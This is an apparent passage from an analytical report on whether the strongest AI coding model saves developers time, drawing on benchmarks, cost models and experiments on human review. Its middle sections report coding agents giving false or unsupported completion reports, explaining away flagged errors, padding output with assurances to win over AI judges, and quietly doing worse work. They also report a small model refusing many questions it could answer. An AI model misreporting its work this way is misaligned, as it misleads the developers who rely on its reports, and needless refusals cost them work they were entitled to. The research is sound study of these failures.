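The Remote Labor Index applies a paying client's standard to a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and web apps. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200.

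An agent does the whole project alone, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the aim as a quality that a paying client would accept.

When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the test that October, the best agent scored 2.5%. Eight months later the top rate was 16%, as The Decoder reported, and in November 2026 Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

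Those rates can be converted into hours for a project that takes 11.5 hours by hand. This example assumes that checking the AI's version takes one hour and, as harshly as GDPval did, that every failure means doing the whole job by hand. At a 2.5% success rate, delegating takes 12.2 hours on average, longer than having the client's own staff do the work from the start. At 21.3% it takes about 10 hours. At 41.3% it takes 7.75, which saves nearly four hours even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. The real figure would differ because projects vary in length and a failed attempt often contains something worth keeping.

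Much of this work has little to do with software. The index is useful here mainly as a second estimate of how much the strongest model adds, based on people's judgments of finished projects rather than code.

### Why the scores overstate everyday failure

Benchmark builders choose difficult tasks, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. The 49.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how likely an agent is to fix an ordinary bug correctly.

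The first FrontierCode results give a rough estimate of how much task difficulty matters. Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. Because these sets are nested, the score on each third can be worked out by subtraction. If every task counts equally, Opus 4.8 scored about 13% on the hardest third, 55% on the middle third and 87% on the easiest. These figures are approximate because each reported score comes from whichever effort level did best on that set. Even so, the same model can look nearly useless or quite dependable, depending on which third a team's tasks resemble. Maintainers put forward even the tasks in the easiest third as challenging.

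The standard is also higher than the one people meet. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. People and AI systems checking the merged code repeatedly found overlooked cases, and one automated audit found a security hole. Given METR's 68%, a fair number of human contributors would fail these tests too.

Other features of the benchmarks make their tasks easier for AI than much ordinary company work. A freelance project with a clear brief is easier to hand over than a vague request at a company where few people understand the system. Well-run open-source projects also tend to write down their conventions, which many firms never do. None of these benchmarks measures how much these differences matter.

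### How much a stronger model removes

Failure rates are a better guide than success rates to how much repair is left for people. Moving from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 nearly doubles the success rate on the Remote Labor Index, but unacceptable projects fall by only a quarter, from about 79 in 100 to 59. On FrontierCode 2.0, the same move shrinks the gap to a perfect score by about 7%, from 54.5 points to 50.9. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and keeping Fable 5.2 for ambitious, open-ended work.

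The advantage of a strong model seems to grow with the difficulty of the task. Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by about 10 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by almost 28 on the harder version 2.0. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) accurately advertised a model within one point of Fable 5.1 on version 1.1 at 64% lower cost, but SWE-2 trails Fable 5.1 by 8.5 points on version 2.0. A team that tried both models on well-described, moderate tasks would reasonably conclude that the cheaper one was just as good, then find that it did worse on vaguer tasks.

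Stronger models can also fail in milder ways, which a success rate doesn't show. METR sorted the maintainers' reasons for rejection and found that Claude Opus 4 had barely more mergeable changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, many of its failures were now correct but badly written code rather than code that failed the tests. In the time formula, p hardly changed while c, the time to repair a caught error, presumably fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earlier produced more mergeable changes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. A busy reviewer is most likely to let those failures through.

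### What extra effort adds

An effort setting is easiest to understand from the way Cognition trains one. During training, SWE-2 attempts tasks and receives a reward

R = S − λC

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost of the computation, and λ is a penalty that differs for each effort level. With λ at 0.01 per dollar, spending another dollar pays off only if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. A smaller λ teaches the model to keep working for smaller gains.

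The same formula describes a customer's choice. If a success is worth V dollars, the customer wants to maximize VS − C, and dividing by V gives S − C/V. So λ corresponds to 1/V, and high effort suits tasks where success is worth a lot. Cognition derived its penalties from the starting model's trade-off between cost and performance, not from any customer's costs, so each team has to work out which level fits.

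On FrontierCode 1.1, SWE-2 took an average of 53 steps per task at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at max. Cognition says the two higher levels do better on complex tasks, where the model plans and checks more, while medium is efficient on simple and intermediate ones.

Opus 5.5 apparently gained nothing from effort settings above medium. A table by the comparison site LLM Reference, *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, lists its 54.6% score at medium effort. Cognition says it runs each model at every available effort level and publishes the best result. If it did so here, no higher level scored better. One possible reason is that FrontierCode penalizes changes that go beyond the request, and a model that works longer has more chances to make them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

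Fable 5.2's headline results also came from settings below its top one, "max". Its FrontierCode score is from "xhigh", one level below, and its 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is from "high", two levels below. That 41.3% is almost twice what Opus 5.5 scored at its highest available effort. SWE-2 at medium effort also beat Cognition's previous model, with 58% fewer steps and at 81% lower cost. In these comparisons, a better model helped more than extra effort from a weaker one. The evidence for the first half of the advice, to buy the strongest model, is much better than the evidence for the second.

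### The price of an error

Whether a stronger model is worth its price depends on what a failure costs. In the first section's example, a wrong draft takes up 108 minutes on average, counting repairs and the time lost later to errors that checking misses. At $100 per developer hour, that is $180. Each percentage point off the error rate then saves $1.80 per task, so going from 30% wrong to 10% saves $36.

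AI providers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so $1.80 buys 45,000 of them. Ignoring the cost of input tokens, an effort level that adds 45,000 output tokens per task has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to pay for itself.

| Average cost of a wrong draft | Worth paying per task to cut errors by one point |
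|---|---|
| 5 minutes (a throwaway script) | $0.08 |
| 108 minutes (the first section's example) | $1.80 |
| 648 minutes (an escaped error takes 50 hours) | $10.80 |

For serious work, then, a model often costs much less than its mistakes do, so the advice to buy the best one is sound. That advice usually doesn't hold for a throwaway script. Published price comparisons can hide the cost of mistakes. The cost per task in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* covers what the model's provider charges but not the cost of supervision, which is most of the bill in the example above.

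To save money, a team might try a cheaper model first and use a stronger one only when the first fails. This works well when an automatic test can detect the failure, but the saving tends to disappear when a person has to find it. Suppose, using the first section's figures, that the reviewer sends every error found in the weaker model's draft to the stronger model, then checks again. Human time averages about 55 minutes per task, compared with 41 if the stronger model does the task from the start. The difference comes mostly from the weaker model's errors that the first check misses.

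Even where the strongest model is well worth buying, the 30 minutes of specifying and checking remain.

### Harder work and more of it

People rarely give a new model the same tasks as the old one, although the comparisons so far assume they do. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that the model had carried out a migration across a 50-million-line codebase at the payments company Stripe in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the later models with helping its engineers finish software migrations that were "otherwise-infeasible". The vendor chose these success stories, but they show people using the extra ability for larger jobs. If such a migration changed just 1% of Stripe's lines, reading every change at 500 lines an hour would take 1,000 hours, so presumably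 nobody would do it. A migration repeats similar edits, so a team can read a sample and rely on its tests. The risk is then in the few places where the edit should have been different.

Even when a model improves at everything, a team can end up with more repairs if it starts delegating harder tasks. The following example uses the rough results for Opus 4.8 and treats each third's distance from a perfect score as its failure rate, which somewhat overstates failure. A cautious team that delegates ten tasks from the easiest third has to repair 1.3 of them on average. If a new model fails half as often at every level of difficulty, and the team responds by delegating ten tasks from each third, 7.2 of the 30 need repair. That is more than five times as many repairs as before, most of them in the hardest code.

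That team isn't necessarily worse off. It used to do the other 20 tasks by hand or leave them undone, and it may well be saving time on most of them. But its developers would be right to report spending more of the week fixing the AI's mistakes than they did with the weaker model.

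## Tests of whether models signal their own errors

Developers can tolerate a fairly high failure rate if the agent identifies which changes failed. But language models often present wrong answers as confidently as right ones, partly because of how they are trained and graded. Researchers have measured this in answers to factual questions and, in 2026, in coding agents' reports on their own work.

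### How training produces confident errors

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this produces errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. They show that a model will write false statements at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on an easier task, telling valid statements from plausible false ones.

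Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns. A person's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, but a model that saw it once or never in training can still produce a plausible date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The name of a function in an obscure library is presumably a similar kind of fact.

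None of this forces a model to answer. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, including SWE-bench, from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

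Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability c of being right then expects to score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects to lose 0.2 and should decline.

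How confident an agent should be before handing over a draft depends on the job. Suppose a developer uses drafts without checking them, and the task takes 120 minutes by hand. Compared with an agent that reports it can't do the task, a correct draft saves 120 minutes. A wrong draft that later takes up 300 minutes takes 180 minutes longer than doing the task by hand. That loss is 1.5 times the gain, so the agent should hand over a draft only if its confidence that the draft is correct exceeds 60%. If the error later takes up fifty hours, the threshold is 96%.

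Training on tests gives coding models a similar reason to guess. Cognition's reward for SWE-2 gives an agent that admits defeat the same 0 for success as one that submits a broken fix, so the agent might as well submit whatever it has. But unlike someone sitting an exam, a coding agent can submit its best attempt and also describe its doubts. The tests check only the code, so an honest warning doesn't change this reward. The theory therefore explains why agents submit doubtful code better than it explains why they call it finished.

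AI judges that read the message may be part of the reason. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that such judges can rely on confident closing language. They cite a system that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores but not its accuracy.

### Guessing on factual questions

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. It asks open-ended questions in fields including law, health and software engineering, and the model has to answer from memory. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

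incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered in part. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%.

The table shows results from October and November 2026. Figures marked "about" are derived from the firm's net score, which is correct answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions.

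| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | max | about 69% | 68 | about 22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% | about 65 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | about 59 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | – | – |

Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but nearly a quarter of its definite answers are wrong, compared with about 7% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone who has to act on the answers might well prefer Carbon, even though it leaves more questions unanswered.

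A model's ability to answer correctly and its willingness to abstain are separate properties, and developers can change one without much changing the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points below Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, while Artificial Analysis put their accuracy at 55% and 56%, respectively. In an earlier round of the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Newer models can also abstain less, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score.

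This test covers factual knowledge, not coding. A coding agent can open a file it is unsure about or run the program to check, which a model answering from memory cannot do.

### Confidence scores for code

A probability is a more detailed signal than "I don't know". A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the changes it rates 90% likely to be correct are correct. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes two common measures. The expected calibration error groups outputs by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

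Well-calibrated confidence ratings don't necessarily reduce how much a reviewer has to read. Suppose seven of ten changes are correct. A model that rates every change at 70% has a calibration error of zero, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which changes to read. A model that rates the correct changes at 100% and the incorrect ones at 0% also has a calibration error of zero, and its ratings identify every incorrect change. The Brier score distinguishes the two models, at 0.21 for the first and 0 for the second.

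Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it to rate its work afterwards or by using the probabilities it assigns to its own output, which some commercial models don't expose. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, may make these probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, an old model, which show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

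A single confidence score for a thousand-line change is of limited use, even if it is accurate. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) therefore examines ways to predict which parts of the code are likely to need changing. One approach compares the code with other versions the model could have written and treats the places where they differ as doubtful. A reviewer could then start with the dozen lines most likely to need changing.

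Code can do everything the user requested and still let an attacker in, so a model's confidence may predict whether code works without predicting whether it is secure. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most earlier work examined whether confidence predicts that code works, which leaves the security question open.

### Reports of finished work

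Developers see the message an agent writes when it stops, but rarely a probability. Several studies from 2026 compare these messages with the work the agent did.

The largest set of graded reports comes from *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026). Nine models carried out 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. The agents had at least two hours for each request and built on their own earlier code. The researchers graded each step with hidden tests and classified a sample of 2,157 final reports.

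In 52% of failed steps, the agent gave a clean report, meaning it said the step was complete and named no failing check or missing feature. In another 26%, it named specific problems and stopped anyway. Agents also gave clean reports in 73% of the steps that passed. A clean report is weak evidence of success, because steps with one still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps.

| Model | Steps that failed | Steps that failed despite a clean report |
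|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

A report from Opus 5.5 that names no gaps is some evidence that the work is sound, while one from Grok 4.7 is almost none. The two Claude models named gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, and none of the other seven models did so in more than 37%. How often a model guesses on factual questions appears to be a poor guide to whether it will report gaps in its code. Gemini 4 Argon, one of those seven, almost never guesses on such questions, whereas Opus 5.5 guesses on half of those it can't answer correctly.

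A step counts as failed if it misses a single check, so some of these false reports are about work that was nearly right. The tasks were also much harder than most everyday requests. Both facts make the failure rates higher than a typical team would see, but they don't explain why the reports are so uninformative.

All the models ran at the highest effort setting their software supported. Lack of time was rarely the problem, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. Agents usually stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed. An agent's own tests reflect its reading of the request, so if it misread the request, the tests won't catch the mistake. In successful runs, agents more often checked their work against something independent, such as an official test suite.

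In many failures, the agent had already seen evidence of the fault. In one, Fable 5.1's own checking tool flagged 11 pieces of code, but the model explained the flags away and judged the code acceptable. The session record contained the information needed for a warning.

Unreported failures may also cause later steps to fail. Steps passed 70% of the time after a success but only 14% of the time after a failure. Zeng and colleagues did not test later steps on corrected code, so some of that difference must come from the difficulty of the projects.

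The same problem occurs in ordinary use, but at a lower rate. Yang and colleagues compared 435 agent reports from real conversations with developers against the record of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 such claims, all of which the agents had admitted when challenged, 69% overstated what the work achieved.

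Asking an agent to check its own work doesn't necessarily reveal errors. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to verify a feature item by item. The agent replied that all ten tasks were complete and the feature worked. When the developer tried it, it failed immediately because the database lacked a column.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents could build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

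Anthropic and OpenAI say their models are improving. According to Anthropic's September system card, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it has completed a task. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, though these flags also cover behavior other than false reports. In November 2026, OpenAI also reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so.

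### Why plausible errors are slow to find

When code crashes, the reviewer has somewhere to start. Code that is wrong but plausible runs, looks like the rest of the project and passes the tests, so the reviewer has to work out what the code should do in each situation and compare that with what it does. This takes about as long for a good change as for a bad one.

In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent had to make sure that every table in a database had the same indexes, the lookup structures that keep searches fast. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But if a table already had a composite key, one made from several columns, the agent's code stopped before the lines that add missing indexes. A table with a composite key but no indexes would stay without them. To find this error, a reviewer has to think of that combination and trace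 the code through it, and nothing in the tests or the agent's report suggests doing so.

Resolving a false claim takes time even after a developer notices it. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, on average the developer wrote 4.3 more messages and the agent worked for another 12.7 minutes. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few cases were much longer than the rest. These figures leave out false claims that nobody challenged, as well as the time developers spent reading, thinking and testing between messages, which is probably most of the human effort.

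### What reliable marks would save

The earlier figure of 36 minutes per task for the weaker model assumed perfect marks, but real marks miss some errors and raise false alarms. In the results from Zeng and colleagues, the agent named a shortcoming or left no final report in 27% of successful steps. The table combines that figure with the 68% of failed steps in which Opus 5.5 named gaps. It uses the same times as before, two minutes to look for a mark and 20 for a full check.

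| Marks | 30% of drafts wrong | 10% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, so people check everything | 62.4 | 40.8 |
| Every error marked, no false alarms | 36 | 20 |
| Every error marked, false alarms on 27% of good drafts | 39.8 | 24.9 |
| 68% of errors marked, false alarms on 27% of good drafts | 60.9 | 31.9 |

Marks of this quality save almost no time with the weaker model and about nine minutes with the stronger one, because fewer of the stronger model's errors go unmarked. Missed errors do more damage here than false alarms, especially in serious work. If an escaped error takes up fifty hours, relying on these marks takes 320 minutes per task with the weaker model and 118 with the stronger, compared with 224 and 95 for checking everything. In that kind of work, reviewers can use the marks to decide where to look first, but not as a substitute for checking everything.

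The calculation probably understates the harm from false alarms, because it assumes that people take every alarm seriously. With the stronger model, nearly four in five alarms would be false. A reviewer who learns this may start to skip checks, including those prompted by true alarms.

False alarms also add up when a tool checks many statements. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of its work. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims and wrongly flagged only about 2% of the sound ones. But the reports contained nearly six claims each, so if the detector's mistakes are independent, about one in eight entirely accurate reports would get a false alarm.

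An agent that declines a task it could have done takes up more of people's time than one that raises a false alarm, because someone then has to do the whole job by hand. In *Know2Guess* (2026), another test of factual questions, a small model, Qwen3-8B, declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Suppose a coding agent behaved the same way and would otherwise get 30% of its drafts wrong. If it declined only the tasks it would get wrong, people would spend an average of 48 minutes per task. The needless refusals would raise that to 78 minutes, more than if people checked every draft from an agent that never admits a failure.

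## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

Agents rarely flag their own errors reliably, so the time saved by delegating to them depends on how well people check the output and what they do with it. Controlled experiments can measure this. Researchers randomly choose which tasks or people get an AI system, so neither group has easier work on average. Any large difference in time or quality is then probably due to the AI. Workplace records are harder to interpret because developers tend to use AI on the tasks it suits.

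### The slowdown of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one such experiment, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and completed 246 of them. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before METR randomly decided whether they could use it. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models.

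Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that took 119 minutes with AI, a typical developer would have guessed about 149 minutes without it, but the actual figure was about 100. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and their forecasts were even less accurate.

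The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, and a method that accounts for chance in which developers took part gives a somewhat wider range. The trial is therefore only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much better evidence that AI did not save them the 20% they believed it had, which is a reason to distrust developers' own estimates of time saved.

Developers didn't have to use the tools, so being allowed to use them shouldn't have slowed them down unless they misjudged when the tools would help. Apparently they often did. They accepted fewer than 44% of the pieces of code that Cursor generated. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then discarded the changes and solved it by hand.

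METR also recorded the developers' screens and labeled what they were doing about every ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts. Compared with when they worked without AI, they were idle somewhat more of the time and spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up.

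The 9% seems too small for repair to be the main reason AI slowed developers down. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, reviewing and waiting would add about 15 minutes, less than the 19-minute slowdown even if AI saved no time on writing code. The rest must have gone on prompting, idle time and other work. Some of that other work was probably repair, because METR counted testing and debugging separately from reviewing. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Revisions after colleagues reviewed the pull requests took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

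These developers were unusually hard to help because they knew their projects well enough to work fast by hand, and the projects had high standards and averaged over a million lines of code. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay for an odd case of compatibility with older versions, and that the model lacked that information. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task a developer knew best. They say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

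### Developers who won't work without AI

A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The participants worked on more than 800 tasks, each again randomly assigned to a condition.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
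| Late 2025, ten returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR worried more that the data left out certain developers and tasks. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

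Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, seven take 95 minutes and three take 20, so AI cuts the total time by 27.5%. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is 5%.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on one task while an agent ran on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speedup and only very weak evidence of its size. It thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, but the evidence is mostly conversations with developers, whose estimates were far off in the first trial. As agents improve, even fewer people will agree to work without them, so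 missing tasks will become a bigger problem.

METR has also tried cheaper measures. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI made it 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. In another study, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long tasks in 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its staff would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR's researcher considers these figures a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is much lower. One likely reason is that people give agents jobs they would never have spent a day on themselves.

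### Two models on the same task

If nobody will work without AI, researchers can still compare a stronger model with a weaker one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a November pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same script, which further trains an existing AI model, run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

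This pilot is the most direct experimental support here for the advice to buy the strongest model. Human time fell by 45%, compared with about a third in the first section's invented example. But the task probably favors the stronger model, because people can time the script and see at once which of the model's ideas made it faster. Someone who has to read the code to check it might gain much less, though one pilot on one task isn't enough to show how much less.

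### Stronger models and the quality of finished work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) compared more models on shorter tasks outside software. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each received one of 13 models or none. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included evaluating vendor contracts and analyzing the results of a trial. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 per task and another $15 if the grade was 5 or higher.

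People took about 8% less time, or two minutes less per task, for each year later that their model was released. Using a model trained with ten times as much computing power cut the time by about 6%, but this effect was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). On tasks that needed several steps with outside tools, the effect of newer models was too small to distinguish from zero. These results are weak evidence about coding agents because the participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools.

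The quality results come from the analysis and writing tasks, where Merali also had the models do the work alone.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| People with AI | about 4.35, whichever model they used |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6, and above 6 for the best |

People improved on the weaker models' work, but with the strongest models they handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone. This cost them money, because an unedited answer from one of those models would usually have earned the bonus.

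Merali concludes that people edited good drafts down towards their own standard, but the average grades don't show what anyone changed and could have other explanations. Participants rated their use of the chatbot at 3.59 out of 5, so some presumably wrote much of the work themselves. They may also have described the task to the model less completely than Merali did.

The plateau doesn't appear in all such work. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that ten times the computing power raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely grades vary) and made the translators 12.3% faster. The improvement in grades was modest, but quality did rise with the model.

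The later experiment means that a buyer who follows the strongest-model rule can be fairly confident of saving time but not of getting better work. A stronger model produces fewer bad drafts, but that helps less if people also rewrite the good ones. Code reviewers can do the same when they ask for changes to sound code because they would have written it differently, which adds to the review load without reducing errors. Software teams have some protection because they can run the same tests before and after an edit to see whether it broke anything, which isn't possible with a consultant's report.

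### When better advice gets less attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Some of it may be sensible, since in the first section's example checking stopped being worthwhile once errors were rare enough. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to show that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop checking it. In a simplified version, suppose a worker gains 1 from a correct decision and loses 0.2 by checking, which always finds the right answer. Checking is then worth 0.8, so the worker checks an AI that is right 75% of the time but not one that is right 85% of the time. The better AI lowers the share of correct decisions from 100% to 85%.

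To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so the right answers were known. Recruiters had either no tool or one whose recommendations were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The instructions stated the tool's accuracy, and recruiters could earn up to $20 extra for accurate decisions. They practiced on 12 applications with feedback, and the main results cover the other 32. The figures below add each tool's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without a tool.

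| Tool's accuracy | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Score out of 10, including confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 | 72% | 7.1 |
| 75% | 30 | 75% | 7.4 |
| 85% | 19 | 74% | 7.2 |
| Over 99% | 19 | 85% | 7.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent far less time on each application than those with the 75% tool, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no tool. So the 75% tool made people more careful than usual, perhaps because they had to weigh each recommendation against their own judgment, and the 85% tool did not make them less attentive.

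The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is weaker. The two groups made about the same share of correct decisions. The group with the 85%-accurate tool did worse only on the 10-point score, which gives more credit for confident correct answers, and that difference was of borderline statistical significance. The results still show that improving the tool may not help its users much, since the recruiters' error rate stayed at about 25% while the tool's fell from 25% to 15%.

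Recruiters using the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. They did worse because they also rejected good recommendations, so inattention can't fully explain their results. Even recruiters who knew that their tool was right in more than 99% of cases made the correct decision only 85% of the time. More experienced recruiters did worse than novices with this tool and better with the 75% tool, which fits Dell'Acqua's explanation that they relied more on their own judgment. Doing so helps when the AI is often wrong but reduces accuracy when the AI is better than the expert.

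### Can careless review cancel out a better model?

Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes get better results from worse AI, because it keeps people alert. For coding agents, attention would have to drop very far for this to happen. In the first section's example, the weaker model gets 30% of drafts wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so six drafts in 100 go out with an error. The stronger model gets 10% wrong, so only two do. As many errors would get through with the stronger model only if reviewers' catch rate fell to 40%. Even if they caught none and still spent 20 minutes on each check, human time would average 60 minutes per task, slightly below the weaker model's 62.4.

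A small upgrade is easier to cancel out. If a new model gets 9% of drafts wrong instead of 10%, but reviewers catch about 78% of the errors instead of 80%, the same number get through. A team could easily become that much less careful after hearing the new model is better, and probably nobody would notice.

None of these experiments measured how many errors reviewers catch in AI-written code. Recruiters had no code to run and no tests to consult, and they knew their tool's error rate, which a software team usually doesn't. METR's first trial measured time on tasks that developers tried to keep under two hours, and left out the wait for a reviewer, which can matter more across a whole company. (Reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, according to Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*.)

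Researchers could test human review directly by planting known errors in AI-written changes and asking developers to review them. They could show every reviewer the same faulty change and vary only the agent's message, to see whether a confident explanation makes reviewers more likely to miss errors. Some reviewers would read that the work is complete and tested, some would read that the agent is unsure about one function, and others would get no message. Researchers could also vary the share of faulty changes to see whether reviewers miss errors more often when errors are rare.

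Such an experiment takes longer when errors are rare. To have a good chance of distinguishing reviewers who catch 80% of errors from reviewers who catch 60%, each group has to be shown about 80 errors. At 20 minutes per review, that takes each group about 270 hours (800 reviews) if one change in ten is faulty, and about 2,700 hours if one in a hundred is. Researchers can reduce the hours by planting more errors, but reviewers who find a fault in every third change will probably stay alert, as the recruiters with the 75% tool did. They would then catch a larger share of errors than a team whose agent is nearly always right.

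## Records from firms and code repositories

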